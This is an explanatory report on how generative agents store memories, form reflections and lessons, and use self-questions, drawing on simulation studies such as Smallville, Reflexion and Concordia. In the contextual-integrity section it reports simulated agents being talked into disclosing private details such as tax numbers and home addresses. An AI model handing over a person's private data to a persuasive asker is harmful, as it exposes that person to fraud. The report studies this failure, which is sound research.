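A model can make inferences even when the prompt asks only for facts. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI interviewer that keeps notes on each participant, using a prompt that asks for a short summary of the facts. In the paper's example, a participant mentions being born in New Hampshire and enjoying nature there. The notes list New Hampshire as the place of birth, which the participant stated. They also describe the participant as "outdoorsy", with potentially a lot of time spent outdoors, which is a guess based on one remark. Both entries have the same format, and the model uses both to choose its next question.

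*Towards Human-Like Interaction* (2026) treats memories as evidence and reflections as interpretations of that evidence. It adds that giving a plausible account of one's past decisions and accurately identifying what changed in them are different abilities.

### How a mistake becomes evidence

Suppose Wolfgang hurries past Klaus twice on his way to class, and the model concludes that Wolfgang is avoiding Klaus. The next time they meet, the program retrieves this conclusion, and the model has Klaus walk by without a greeting. Wolfgang doesn't greet him either, and the program stores the accurate observation that they passed in silence. In the next round of reflection, the silence looks like new evidence that Wolfgang is avoiding Klaus. The old conclusion also appears in the numbered list, in the same form as the observations, so the model can cite it as evidence too.

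Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this kind of loop "error reproduction". A wrong conclusion influences what an agent does, and the records of what it did lead the model to the same conclusion again. Deleting the original conclusion may not end the loop, because the silent meeting stays in memory, along with anything the model has since concluded from it. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) considers this worse than ordinary forgetting in one respect, because the agent keeps reconstructing a bad memory rather than just losing a good one.

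*ScioMind* (2026), a social simulation, deliberately includes part of this loop. After every time step, each agent generates a reflection on the messages it received, how far its beliefs moved and how confident it is. Accumulated reflections then strengthen an anchor that holds the agent's beliefs in place. This may be a fair model of stubborn people, but repetition doesn't make the beliefs more accurate.

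Most measurements of such errors come from agents that do tasks instead of simulating people, because a task has a right answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, used ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver works out the rule that changes one coloured grid into another. They took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved every time without memory, then had it build up general advice from them one at a time, with the correct solutions available. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles. When it drew its advice from all 19 at once, it still solved every one, so the repeated updating caused the drop.

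Zhang and colleagues then varied what the model could see and change as it drew new conclusions. They measured accuracy after 400 steps.

| How the memory grew | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model rewrote its earlier conclusions | 43.2% |
| It saw its earlier conclusions and added new ones | 50.0% |
| It added new conclusions without seeing earlier ones | 70.0% |
| It drew no conclusions and kept the raw records | 76.6% |

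The second row is the closest to Smallville, where the program never rewrites a reflection but shows old ones to the model. Hiding the earlier conclusions raised accuracy by 20 points, which is good evidence that mistakes in one conclusion carry over into the next. This problem should affect Smallville's agents less, because they also keep their observations. In a related experiment, agents that could keep raw records were about twice as accurate as agents that had to turn everything into conclusions.

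A common fault was that conclusions lost the conditions under which they held. Across a sequence of 15 science tasks, a single memory kept for all the tasks gained overgeneralized entries about five times as fast as separate memories for each task, according to a language model that labelled the entries.

Wang and colleagues tested whether it is better to save a conclusion or to use it once and discard it. Discarding gave higher success rates in all four settings they tried, by 3.3 to 28 points. The largest gap was on simulated household tasks with the model Llama-4-Scout, where the success rate was 54.7% with discarding and 26.7% with saving. They also found that in most of six settings, conclusions that descended from a harmful conclusion were more often harmful themselves. This is consistent with inherited errors but doesn't prove them, because a conclusion counted as harmful if agents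 did at least five points worse when they had retrieved it, which could also happen if the program tended to retrieve it for harder tasks.

Correct conclusions can still help an agent. In another test, on 30 tasks, an agent succeeded 23% of the time with no supplied rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with incorrect ones. Compared with having no rules, that is about five more tasks completed with the correct rules and about one fewer with the incorrect ones.

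False conclusions can also last a long time. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examined logs of GPT-3.5 agents that reflected after each failed attempt at a household task. In 16 tasks, at least half of the agent's later reflections were near copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 reflections saved in those tasks mentioned the right object. One agent had to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine. Its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave for 14 attempts in a row, although the program restated the correct task every time.

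When the researchers wiped the memory before each attempt, the agent solved two of the 16 tasks on its first try. Those two had previously taken seven and eight attempts. It still failed the other 14, so the false reflections were often not the only problem. GPT-4o-mini, a somewhat later model, always mentioned the right object but also solved only two tasks.

It is unclear how far these results carry over to simulated people, who have no task to fail. *MicroVerse* (2026), an instrument for measuring how agents' self-written identities drift over long simulations, is closer to Klaus's situation. The length of a run should matter a good deal. Smallville ran for two simulated days, and according to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a wrong reflection does limited damage in a short-lived agent but could influence thousands of decisions in one that runs for weeks.

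### What cited evidence can catch

The pointers let a researcher trace a reflection back to the observations it rests on, which can expose a conclusion that has no relevant evidence. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, requiring citations should also make baseless generalizations less likely, but the cited events may be unrepresentative. A reader can check that the statements cited for Klaus's dedication are about research, but can't tell from them how many afternoons he spent on something else. Citations wouldn't expose the mistake about Wolfgang either, because the hurried encounters and the silent meeting did happen in the simulation.

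The 2023 procedure also does not check the citations. The model generates the citation numbers along with the conclusion, and the program turns them into pointers. Dixit and colleagues tested a stricter rule, under which the agent had to quote the exact step that failed before explaining it. The agent solved two of the 16 tasks, the same as with no memory. When ordinary program code picked out the failed steps instead, 86% of the reflections mentioned the right object and the agent solved three tasks. One extra task is a small gain, but the false descriptions of the task had largely disappeared.

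Undoing a mistake requires knowing what it has influenced. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, argues that auditing a memory requires a record of both its sources and its later influence. In Smallville, a program could follow the pointers in reverse to find every reflection that cites the false one about Wolfgang. But no pointer connects that reflection to the silent meeting it caused. To trace that effect, the program would have to record which memories were in the prompt each time an agent acted. Wang and colleagues kept such a record for stored conclusions to analyze inherited errors.

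Some newer memory systems are designed to keep conclusions separate from evidence. *Eywa* (2026) never rewrites the raw evidence, links each derived belief to its sources, and can repair or reject the belief later. *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) stores opinions separately from facts and gives each opinion a confidence score between 0 and 1.

*Belief Memory* (2026) updates its confidence scores as evidence arrives, using a rule known as noisy-OR. In its standard form, if the separate pieces of evidence have strengths p₁, p₂ and so on, the combined confidence is

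1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

Three pieces of evidence, each with strength 0.5, give a confidence of 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875. The rule assumes that the pieces are independent. Klaus's two hurried encounters with Wolfgang may be independent, but the silent meeting isn't, because the conclusion helped to cause it. The formula would still raise the confidence. The strengths are also the model's own estimates, and *Belief Memory* notes that they are not calibrated probabilities.

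### Expert reflection

The agents built from two-hour interviews use a different kind of reflection. In the 2024 study, Park and colleagues worried that a model given only the transcript might overlook information the participant never stated outright. They therefore had GPT-4o write four sets of notes on each transcript, one each as a psychologist, a behavioural economist, a political scientist and a demographer. For each role, they prompted the model to imagine being an expert with a PhD observing the interview and to write more than 5 but fewer than 20 notes.

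The notes differ a good deal in how far they go beyond the interview. The demographer records that one man is an inventory specialist who earns $3,000 to $5,000 a month, which mostly condenses what he said. The behavioural economist connects his wish to save for a relaxing vacation with his possible move into management, and concludes that he values a balance between money and leisure. The psychologist infers a strong desire for personal freedom from his enjoyment of travelling for work and his frustration with an overprotective mother.

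The program generates these notes once and saves them. When a survey question comes in, it asks the model which of the four experts could answer it best. A question about legalizing marijuana would probably go to the political scientist. The program then adds all of that expert's notes to the transcript and leaves out the other three sets.

For a multiple-choice question, the model has to describe the kind of person who would choose each option and consider why this participant might choose it. It then weighs the options and predicts an answer. The model uses this reasoning only for that answer, but it uses the notes for every question that goes to the same expert.

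In expert reflection, the model draws every note directly from the transcript, so the notes don't form a tree and one mistaken note can't become evidence for another. The transcript also stays in the prompt and may contain evidence against a mistaken note. But a mistake can still affect the answer to every question sent to that expert. The prompt doesn't require citations, so checking a note means searching the whole interview.

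The political scientist's notes on the same man describe him as a Republican who strongly supports his party's views on drug policy, and also as a supporter of legal marijuana. He may well hold both views, or the model may have overstated the first.

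## Lessons: conclusions about what to do next time

A lesson is a saved conclusion about what to do differently next time, based on whether an earlier attempt went well or badly. Suppose Isabella holds her Valentine's Day party and only two people come. A reflection might be that her neighbours prefer quiet evenings. A lesson might be that next time she should invite people in person a week ahead. "Klaus is dedicated to his research" is not a lesson, because it isn't based on a good or bad outcome and doesn't include advice for another attempt.

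The 2023 procedure has no step for producing lessons. Smallville has no score for how an agent's day went, and the program asks the model for insights, not advice. Most research on lessons uses agents that do tasks, where success is easy to define.

### Reflexion

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard early design. A language model, called the actor, attempts a task, and an evaluator scores the attempt using software tests, a simple rule or another language model. If the attempt fails, a model receives the record of the attempt, the score and any earlier lessons, and writes a short explanation of what went wrong and what to do instead. The program adds this text to the actor's next prompt and restarts the task, without changing the model's weights.

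In one simulated household task, an agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up the mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stood, then went to desk 2, which had no lamp, and tried twice to switch one on. In its post-mortem, the agent concluded that it had failed because it hadn't looked for the lamp first, and noted that the lamp was on desk 1. On the next attempt it went straight to desk 1, took the mug and turned on the lamp.

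The diagnosis looks wrong, because the successful attempt also began with the mug. The improvement probably came from the note about the lamp's location. Such a note helps only when the agent gets the same room again with everything in the same place, which rarely happens to people.

The agents completed 130 of 134 household tasks with up to 12 rounds of lessons. Agents that started again without lessons stopped improving after six or seven attempts. Shinn and colleagues also found that, on questions about Wikipedia articles, adding the written lesson to the record of the last attempt raised accuracy by 8 percentage points over the record alone.

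Useful lessons also depend on the agent reliably knowing whether its attempt succeeded. On 50 hard programming problems, GPT-4 solved 60% with neither software tests nor post-mortems, and 68% with both. With only tests it stayed at 60%, and with only post-mortems it fell to 52%. Without tests, the agent couldn't tell when its program was already correct and kept making harmful edits. Each 8-point difference is only four problems, so the exact sizes mean little.

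Reflexion didn't help on a simulated shopping site. Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts at 100 requests because the agent showed no sign of improving and its reflections on its failures weren't useful. They think the task needed more varied exploration than the agent produced.

Reflexion keeps only the latest one to three lessons. Shinn and colleagues set this limit to fit the context windows of the time, but Sheverev and colleagues think it also keeps the prompt from filling with contradictory advice.

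### ExpeL

A note about desk 1 doesn't help an agent in another house. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes a method meant to produce lessons that carry over to new tasks. The agent first practises on training tasks, using Reflexion to retry the ones it fails. The program then shows GPT-4 a failed and a successful attempt at the same task, or several successes at different tasks, and prompts it to revise a list of general rules.

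The model can add a rule, edit one, vote for one or vote against one. A new rule starts with a score of 2. An edit or a vote in favour adds 1, a vote against subtracts 1, and the program deletes any rule that reaches 0. A rule that gets two votes against it and none in favour therefore disappears, which gives some protection against a bad first guess.

In the test, the agent gets one attempt at each new task. Its prompt contains all the rules and the successful practice attempts most similar to the task. One rule was to consider an item's nature and typical use when searching for it. An agent with this rule looked for a pan on the stove burners and found one at once, while an agent without the rules searched drawers, countertops and cabinets.

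The success rate rose from 40% to 59% on household tasks and from 28% to 39% on Wikipedia questions. The rules mattered more for the questions, while the examples of past successes mattered more for the household tasks.

Zhao and colleagues also tried giving GPT-4 the individual post-mortems when it wrote the rules. Accuracy on the questions dropped from 39% to 29%, almost its starting level. They suspect that invented details in some post-mortems misled the model. Dixit and colleagues' agent, with its 14 reflections about the wrong object, shows how that can happen.

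### Testing a lesson before saving it

Work in 2025 and 2026 has focused on which lessons to keep. The Memory-R1 system trains a model to decide when to add, update or delete a memory, rewarding it when later answers are correct. According to Sheverev and colleagues, about 152 question-and-answer pairs were enough for Memory-R1 to beat strong earlier systems.

*From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests each lesson on the decision that produced it. After a task, the model picks up to five decisions that mattered, labels each as a success or a mistake, and drafts a lesson from each. For each lesson, the program then recreates the prompt for the original decision and computes the probability of each possible action, once with the lesson and once without.

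It measures the size of the change by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the set of probabilities without the lesson, P′ the set with it, and M their average, the divergence is

½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ P′ log₂(P′/M)

where the sums run over the possible actions. It is 0 if the lesson changes nothing and 1 if the two sets have no action in common. A lesson from a mistake has to reach 0.12, and a lesson from a success 0.05.

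Suppose there are two possible actions and the mistaken one has a probability of 80%. A lesson that lowers this to 70% scores about 0.01, so the program rejects it. A lesson that lowers it to 30% scores about 0.19 and passes. A lesson that raised the mistaken action from 30% to 80% would also score about 0.19, so the program checks the direction of the change too. A lesson from a success must make the original action more likely and leave it as the top choice. A lesson from a mistake must make the original action less likely or make a different action the top choice.

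Most of the 2,785 lessons in the analysis barely changed the probabilities. Some made a mistake more likely or a successful action less likely, the opposite of what the model had drafted them to do. The table gives success rates for Qwen3.5-27B on 402 new household tasks.

| Lessons kept | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 61.2% |
| All | 73.4% |
| Those with a large enough effect | 74.9% |
| Those with a large enough effect in the right direction | 96.3% |

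Checking the direction produced nearly all of the gain from filtering. The system also stored 41% fewer lessons than if it had kept them all.

The check is crude in ways these numbers don't show. In the household tasks it considers only the first token of each action, so it can miss errors about which object to use. The labels "success" and "mistake" also come from the model. And the check needs a list of possible actions to compare, which an open conversation between two simulated neighbours doesn't provide.

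### One lesson in a donation game

Simulated people have something like a score when they play economic games. In a donation game, a donor can give up 1 unit so that a recipient gains 5. Players then switch roles and change partners. Because no pair meets twice, a recipient can never repay the donor directly, and the donor benefits from giving only if other players hear about it.

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), nine agents played this game for 36 rounds. The prompt described each agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and the game as endless. After each choice, the recipient posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism.

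To see how a lesson could work here, suppose Klaus is paired with Maria in the first round and keeps his unit, and her agent posts a complaint. In the second round Klaus is the recipient. Wolfgang's agent has the complaint in its prompt and gives him nothing. Klaus has kept 1 unit and missed out on 5. The model generates the lesson "Keeping my unit cost me a donation, so I should give next time", and the program saves it. In the third round Klaus is the donor again, the lesson is in his prompt, and the model chooses to give.

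Recall is the easy part, because the program puts an agent's whole history into the prompt. No retrieval score is needed.

In Zhu and colleagues' pseudocode, the agent generates its reflection before it receives the payoff, so it can't draw a lesson from a result until a later round. Their sample reflections are mostly arguments for the current choice. For example, one o4-mini agent reasoned that keeping the unit would save 1 now but forfeit many donations later, which a model could work out from the rules before playing.

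### Cooperation without reflective memory

Zhu and colleagues ran the game again without reflective memory. The table shows how often donors gave, averaged over five runs, alongside the results for agents that could reflect but had no public messages.

| Model | Messages and reflection | Messages only | Reflection only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 97% | 0% |
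| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, non-thinking mode | 94% | 99% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 98% | 36% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 98% | 8% |

The two strongest reasoning models kept cooperating without reflective memory, but Kimi-K2-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-Instruct stopped completely. The ordinary chat models in the last four rows all gave at least 98% of the time. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reflection helps weaker models but that the public messages are the main cause of cooperation.

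The table clearly supports them on the messages. Their conclusion about weaker models is shakier, since Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cooperated far more without reflection. Its result with reflection varied a lot between runs (the standard error is 22 points), so the rise without reflection may be partly chance. But its reflections could also have reduced cooperation. In one, the model reasoned that its choice could bring no reward or retaliation later, although the public messages made both possible. Once saved, such a conclusion could have discouraged giving in every later round.

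The collapse of Kimi and Qwen is harder to attribute to chance, because neither gave even once in five runs. Its cause is less clear. Without the reflection module, the agents acted only on the current situation and the public messages, so they may have lost the private record of their own past rounds as well as their reflections. The models were also sensitive to other prompt changes. When Zhu and colleagues kept reflection but removed the instructions on finding an equilibrium, Gemini rose from 60% to 91% and Llama fell from 94% to 58%.

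### Improving or imitating

All these experiments reward agents for doing well, but a researcher who simulates people wants agents that do what people do. The two aims can conflict:

1. Lessons make an agent better at reaching a goal.
2. People often fail to learn from experience, or learn the wrong thing.
3. So better lessons may make an agent a worse model of people.

There is good evidence for the first claim, at least on tasks with a clear score, and some theoretical support in games. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) shows that, under certain assumptions, agents that learn from their opponents' play and respond well to it eventually approach a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only their own choice. But real people often play differently, and *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists a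 guessing game in which language models already play closer to equilibrium than people do.

People also fail to learn. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) had groups play a coordination game five times and counted the rounds they needed to solve it. Between 22% and 28% of the human runs showed no improvement, depending on the type of feedback. People can also react to outcomes that contain no useful information. In rock-paper-scissors, losing to an opponent who plays at random is no reason to change your move, yet *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) found that some players' choices depended on whether they had just won or lost.

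People learn from outcomes too, so an agent that never learned would also be a poor model of them. In the coordination game, most human groups improved. With feedback on whether to go higher or lower, they needed on average 0.91 fewer rounds with each new game. Most of the language-model groups stayed about the same, and one got worse. Similarly, *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) found no sign that language models learned over 15 rounds of an auction. Better lessons could make such agents behave more like people.

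The argument therefore holds only if agents already learn at least as well as people do. That was false in the coordination game, but it may be true elsewhere. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) fitted models to how people and language models played repeated games. Both learned from the value of past results and predicted their opponents' moves, but Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted opponents in a more sophisticated way than people did and also took into account what would have happened if it had chosen differently. For an agent like that, more effective lessons would probably widen the gap between it and people.

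People and agents may improve by the same amount in different ways. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) compared college students with recent agents in unfamiliar games. After a worse score, students set a new personal best on the next try 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. The agents also repeated themselves more. The average similarity between one sequence of actions and the next was 0.66 for agents and 0.54 for students. In rock-paper-scissors, one particular switch often made up more than 60% of a model's moves after a loss, while people followed a mixture of habits. A lesson that raised every agent's score could leave this lack of variety unchanged, or make it worse by giving every agent the same advice.

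A direct test would have people and agents play the same game, with written lessons for only some of the agents, and compare the learning curves and the spread between individuals. Researchers could also change what counts as success. Reflexion doesn't require the evaluator to reward winning, so it could reward matching a particular person's choices. The lessons would then be about imitating that person, including their mistakes. But the lessons would come from the researcher's records of the person, not from anything that had happened to the agent, so they would reveal little about how the person had learned.

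## Self-questioning: how an agent's own questions steer it

A self-question is a question that an agent asks itself, whose text or answer then guides what the agent recalls or does. Unlike a lesson, it contains no advice, but it can still steer the agent by changing which memories reach the prompt and what sort of answer the model generates. In practice, a researcher has usually written the question in advance, with blanks for the names, and the program sends it to the memory search or to the model.

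Self-questions can do three jobs: select memories, frame a decision, or introduce a new line of thought.

### Selecting memories in Smallville

When John met Eddy on his walk, the program ran two queries, one of which came from the template "What is [observer]'s relationship with the [observed entity]?" The program fills in the names and uses the question to score John's memories. The model summarizes the results, and the program adds the summary to the prompt for John's reaction. Park and colleagues don't list such summaries among the entries in the memory stream, so the program presumably writes a new one at the next encounter.

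A query's wording affects which memories are retrieved, because the search compares it with every memory. A question about a relationship is closer to "Eddy is John's son" than to "Eddy has borrowed the car keys." Relying on these two queries also assumes that what matters about other people is how the observer knows them and what they are doing now. Neither query mentions the election, so when Sam walks past, John's memory of Sam's candidacy may be left out of the prompt. The questions that begin a round of reflection are also search queries, but the model generates them from the agent's recent memories.

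### Framing a decision in Concordia

The simulation library Concordia uses questions to shape an agent's decisions. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, took the questions from James March and Johan Olsen, two scholars of political institutions. March and Olsen proposed that people generally act as though they had answered three questions: what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and how someone like them would act in such a situation. They called this the logic of appropriateness, as opposed to a logic of consequences, in which people compare outcomes.

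*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes how a program runs the questions. For each question, the program retrieves any memories the model needs and puts them in the prompt. It also adds the answers to the first two questions to the prompt for the third, and the third answer becomes the agent's action.

In Concordia, each question belongs to a component, a small piece of the program that keeps one short text up to date. Vezhnevets and colleagues write the process as two draws from the language model p:

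zⁱ ~ p(· | fⁱ(z, m))

a ~ p(· | f(z))

Here m is the agent's long-term memory, zⁱ is the current text of component i, z is all of those texts together, and a is the action. The functions f arrange the material into prompts. Because m appears in the first line but not in the second, a memory can affect the action only by changing the text of some component. A memory that isn't retrieved for any of the questions has no effect on what the agent does.

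The answers stay in z, the agent's working memory, until the program updates them. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) add a step to the model in which the program saves the observation, the answers and the action together as a new memory after each action. An answer about what kind of person someone is can then serve as evidence in a later decision, much as a reflection can. *Persona Generators* (2026) prevents this when its agents fill in questionnaires. It uses the same three questions for every item but resets the agent's memory after each item.

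Leibo and colleagues give an example of how one extra question can change what an agent does. Alice sees an apple and a banana, and her memories include that she is hungry and likes apples, so the model will probably have her eat the apple. If the program first asks "How long until Alice's next meal?" and the answer is that she has a feast in an hour, she becomes more likely to do nothing. The researchers call a sequence of such questions a decision logic. They use it to describe how information is organized, and don't claim that people literally talk to themselves this way.

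### Introducing stray thoughts in UXAgent

People also think about things unrelated to what they are doing. *UXAGENT* (2025) describes a system that imitates this in simulated website visitors. The system is meant to help designers find flaws in a usability study before they recruit real participants.

The program runs two loops in parallel, so the agent can keep clicking while the slower work goes on. The fast loop reads the page, updates a plan, and clicks or types. The slow loop generates reflections and runs a "wonder" module. Both loops read from and write to the same memory stream.

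The wonder prompt contains the persona and the memory stream. It instructs the model to produce up to three random thoughts the person might have at that moment, about the page or about something unrelated, such as dinner. In a sample log, an agent shopping for a jacket to wear to networking meetings thinks, "I wonder if I should try making some more connections through social media". Another thought is a worry about paying for essentials without a job. The results are not always questions. The program saves them in the memory stream as "thoughts", the same label it gives to reflections.

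A stray thought affects behaviour only if the program retrieves it later. UXAgent multiplies a version of the Smallville score by a weight for the type of memory:

score = (importance · w₁ + relevance · w₂ + recency · w₃) · w_type

The fast loop gives more weight to recency and the slow loop to relevance. Importance now measures how closely a memory fits the agent's goal, which puts a thought about dinner at a disadvantage. The type weight can make up for this. In an invented example where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are all 1, a worry about money scores 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.4 and a product listing scores 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.7. With a type weight of 1.3 for thoughts and 1 for observations, the worry rises to 1.82 and ranks first, and the next plan may favour cheaper jackets. Reflections would get the same boost, since they are thoughts too.

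The researchers gave 60 agents the goal of buying a jacket in a test shop. Of these, 45 bought something, spending $57.50 on average. Each step took about 8 seconds, compared with about 15 for agents of the 2023 design. Five usability researchers then spent 40 minutes each examining the results. On a five-point scale, they gave the data an average of 3.0 for realism and 3.4 for helpfulness. They rated the agents' reasoning logs, which contain the stray thoughts, 3.4 for helpfulness, compared with 4.8 for interviewing an agent. Some found the logs hard to read.

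The study does not show whether wondering makes the agents more realistic, because it has no run without the wonder module and no comparison with real shoppers.

### A neighbour asks for a loan

In a hypothetical example, Wolfgang asks Klaus, his neighbour in the dorm, to lend him $50 until the end of the month. Klaus's memory stream includes four relevant facts: Wolfgang once lent him a laptop charger before an exam, students in the dorm help one another, Klaus is saving for a research trip, and Wolfgang was late repaying another student. The table shows how two questions could lead Klaus to different actions.

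| | "What would a person like Klaus do in this situation?" | "Which option best serves Klaus's goal?" |
|---|---|---|
| Memories the search favours | The charger; students helping one another | The research trip; the late repayment |
| The model's reasoning | A neighbour who has helped Klaus needs help | A loan puts $50 at risk and earns nothing |
| Action | Klaus lends the money | Klaus declines |

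The first question favours memories and reasons to do with duty, and the second favours those to do with gain. But Klaus's decision also depends on his persona and goals. If his persona described someone who never mixes friendship and money, the first question would probably lead him to refuse the loan. If his goal were to get Wolfgang's help with a project, the second could lead him to agree to it.

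### What happens when the questions change

*A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) reports a similar comparison. In its Concordia simulations, one agent holds a private detail (a social security or tax number, a bank account number or a home address), and another agent tries to get it through conversation. In one condition, the holder's program used the three appropriateness questions. In the other, it kept the question about the situation but replaced the other two with questions about which options were available and which one best served the holder's goal. Each condition had 36 scenarios, each run three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows how many of the 27 conversations in each row ended with the holder sharing the detail.

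| Situation | Appropriateness questions | Goal questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody needs the detail, and the asker has no relevant role | 0 | 4 |
| Nobody needs it here, but the asker handles such details in another job | 2 | 15 |
| Someone needs it, but not the asker | 16 | 17 |
| The asker needs it and is entitled to it | 27 | 27 |

The questions mattered most in the second row. In one of those scenarios, a farmer is planning an irrigation system with a consultant who also works in tax compliance. With the goal questions, the model listed asking for clarification as an option but chose to hand over the farmer's tax number as "the most efficient path forward" for a grant application, although applying for a grant was not part of the job. With the appropriateness questions, the model described the farmer as a careful technical specialist, and he offered a business number instead. The consultant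 also gave different reasons for asking in the two conversations, so the questions may not explain all of the difference. The goal questions led the model to pursue whatever goal the consultant had just brought up and didn't make the farmer better at protecting his interests.

A rise from 2 to 15 is large, but those 27 conversations come from only nine scenarios, and the effect was uneven. Sharing of home addresses rose from one conversation in nine to all nine, while sharing of bank account numbers stayed at one in nine. Ebead and colleagues present the farmer's conversations as illustrations, not as proof that either set of questions protects privacy better. The experiment also replaced two questions at once, so it can't isolate the effect of either one's wording.

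Memories can influence an agent as much as questions do. When the researchers kept the appropriateness questions but gave the holder memories of being a trusting person, the count in the second row rose from 2 to 24. The question "What kind of person am I?" has no fixed effect because the answer depends on the agent's memories.

### Is a theory of human action built into every agent?

Fixed questions build a theory of how people act into an agent. If the prompt always includes the question of what a person like Klaus would do, Klaus will tend to act according to his role. If the simulation then shows that people mostly follow social norms, that result comes partly from the prompt.

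Vezhnevets and colleagues don't see this as a reason to avoid such questions, and they point out that other methods also have theories built in. Game theory, for example, requires the researcher to specify in advance what payoffs each combination of choices produces, which is often unknown. Concordia agents don't need specified payoffs, and they can still pursue a goal if one comes up in an answer.

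The questions are also written in plain language and kept in separate components, so a researcher can read and replace them. Vezhnevets and colleagues sketch a set of questions based on the psychologist Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour. One component would list possible actions, and others would ask how the agent feels about each action, whether most people would approve of it, and how hard it would be to carry out. The saved answers also help to locate mistakes. If an action doesn't follow from the answers, the problem is in the model's last step, but if it follows and is unreasonable, the problem is in the components.

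This is a good argument for writing the theory down, but the questions contain only part of the theory. The model still has to use its training to fill in what a person like Klaus would do. Vezhnevets and colleagues warn that the result may reflect a stereotype of a group instead of its members' real experience. Leibo and colleagues also stretch the theory to cover comparing consequences, which they regard as one more practice that people learn to consider appropriate in certain situations. That makes the theory hard to test, because both lending the money and calculating the risk would fit it.

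### Agents with no questions

*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) treats each chain of questions as a theory to test. Its three main agents are each based on a different psychological account of why people change their attitudes. Two list their attitudes and beliefs and check them for conflicts. The third uses March and Olsen's three questions and follows the psychologist Daryl Bem's idea that people work out their attitudes by observing their own behaviour. A fourth agent, Minimal, runs on the same model, Gemma 2, without any decision logic.

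One test recreated a 1975 experiment in which participants were told to expect to eat a dead worm. After a wait, the experimenter unexpectedly gave them the choice of measuring it instead, and 80% still ate it. The recreation simulated 50 participants with each type of agent. In it, 86% of the Bem agents, 78% and 60% of the two conflict-checking types, and none of the Minimal agents ate the worm.

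Another test recreated a 1959 experiment in which people received money to tell someone that a dull task was enjoyable. Afterwards, those who got less money rated the task more highly. On a scale from −5 to +5, the Bem agents gave it 0.94 after a payment of $5 and −0.02 after $200. The Minimal agents gave it 1.15 after $5 and 1.33 after $200, so they did not show the effect.

This is close to an ablation of self-questions, but the comparison is biased towards the agents that have them, because Matyas and colleagues kept adjusting the simulations until the three theory-based agents reproduced the known results. In early runs, some agents treated the dull task, turning pegs on a board, as meditation. To stop this, the researchers changed the experimenter's instructions, added a memory of finding the task "tedious and somewhat boring", and narrowed the question about what the agent would do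 next. They found they needed all three changes, which suggests that the wording of a question can matter a good deal.

No published experiment seems to have reworded March and Olsen's questions without changing their meaning, or removed them one at a time. Even the order of the questions varies. Concordia starts with the situation, while the Bem agent starts with the person. Vezhnevets and colleagues recommended in 2023 that researchers try many ways of asking, because language models are often sensitive to exact wording. Three years later, Matyas and colleagues still list rewording the prompts and removing individual steps as future work. Joel Leibo, one of Concordia's creators, is an author of both experiments that changed or removed the questions, so tests by other groups would be especially useful.

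## How memory shapes the opinions agents later state

While Isabella was planning her Valentine's Day party, other residents of Smallville kept suggesting ideas, including a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event. These ideas didn't match her persona, but she rarely said no. When Park and colleagues later asked whether she liked English literature, she answered, "Yes, I'm very interested in literature!" and added that she had been looking for ways to encourage creativity in the art community. The researchers concluded that other agents' interests had gradually shaped her own.

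Isabella's answer is a stated opinion. This report uses that term for what an agent says, or the score it gives, when someone asks for its view, whether or not the agent believes anything. Between questions, her program stores a file of sentences, not a setting for how much she likes literature. The model generates her answer from a few of those sentences.

### From a conversation to an answer

Suppose Wolfgang tells Isabella that a poetry reading would be lovely, and she agrees. The program stores the exchange as observations. It may later condense this and similar conversations into a reflection such as "Isabella is interested in literature." When someone asks her about books, the program retrieves the memories that score highest for that question, and the model uses them and her persona to generate an answer. If the program also stores the answer, that answer can appear in the prompt the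 next time the subject comes up.

The content can change at any of these steps. Condensing can remove nearly everything the speakers said. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (Xiao, Yin and Shan, 2023) describes a simulated town of more than a hundred GPT-3.5 agents, in which the program extracts the key information from each conversation. After a man named Karl talked with his grandson Tuvva, Karl's new memory was that Tuvva had learned that connecting with Grandpa Karl can lead to "new and exciting experiences". This memory would be of little use if someone asked Karl the next day what Tuvva thinks about a particular subject.

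Retrieval depends on how a question is worded, so Isabella could seem keen on books when asked about English literature and indifferent when asked how she spends her evenings, even though her stored memories are the same.

### Memory or agreeableness?

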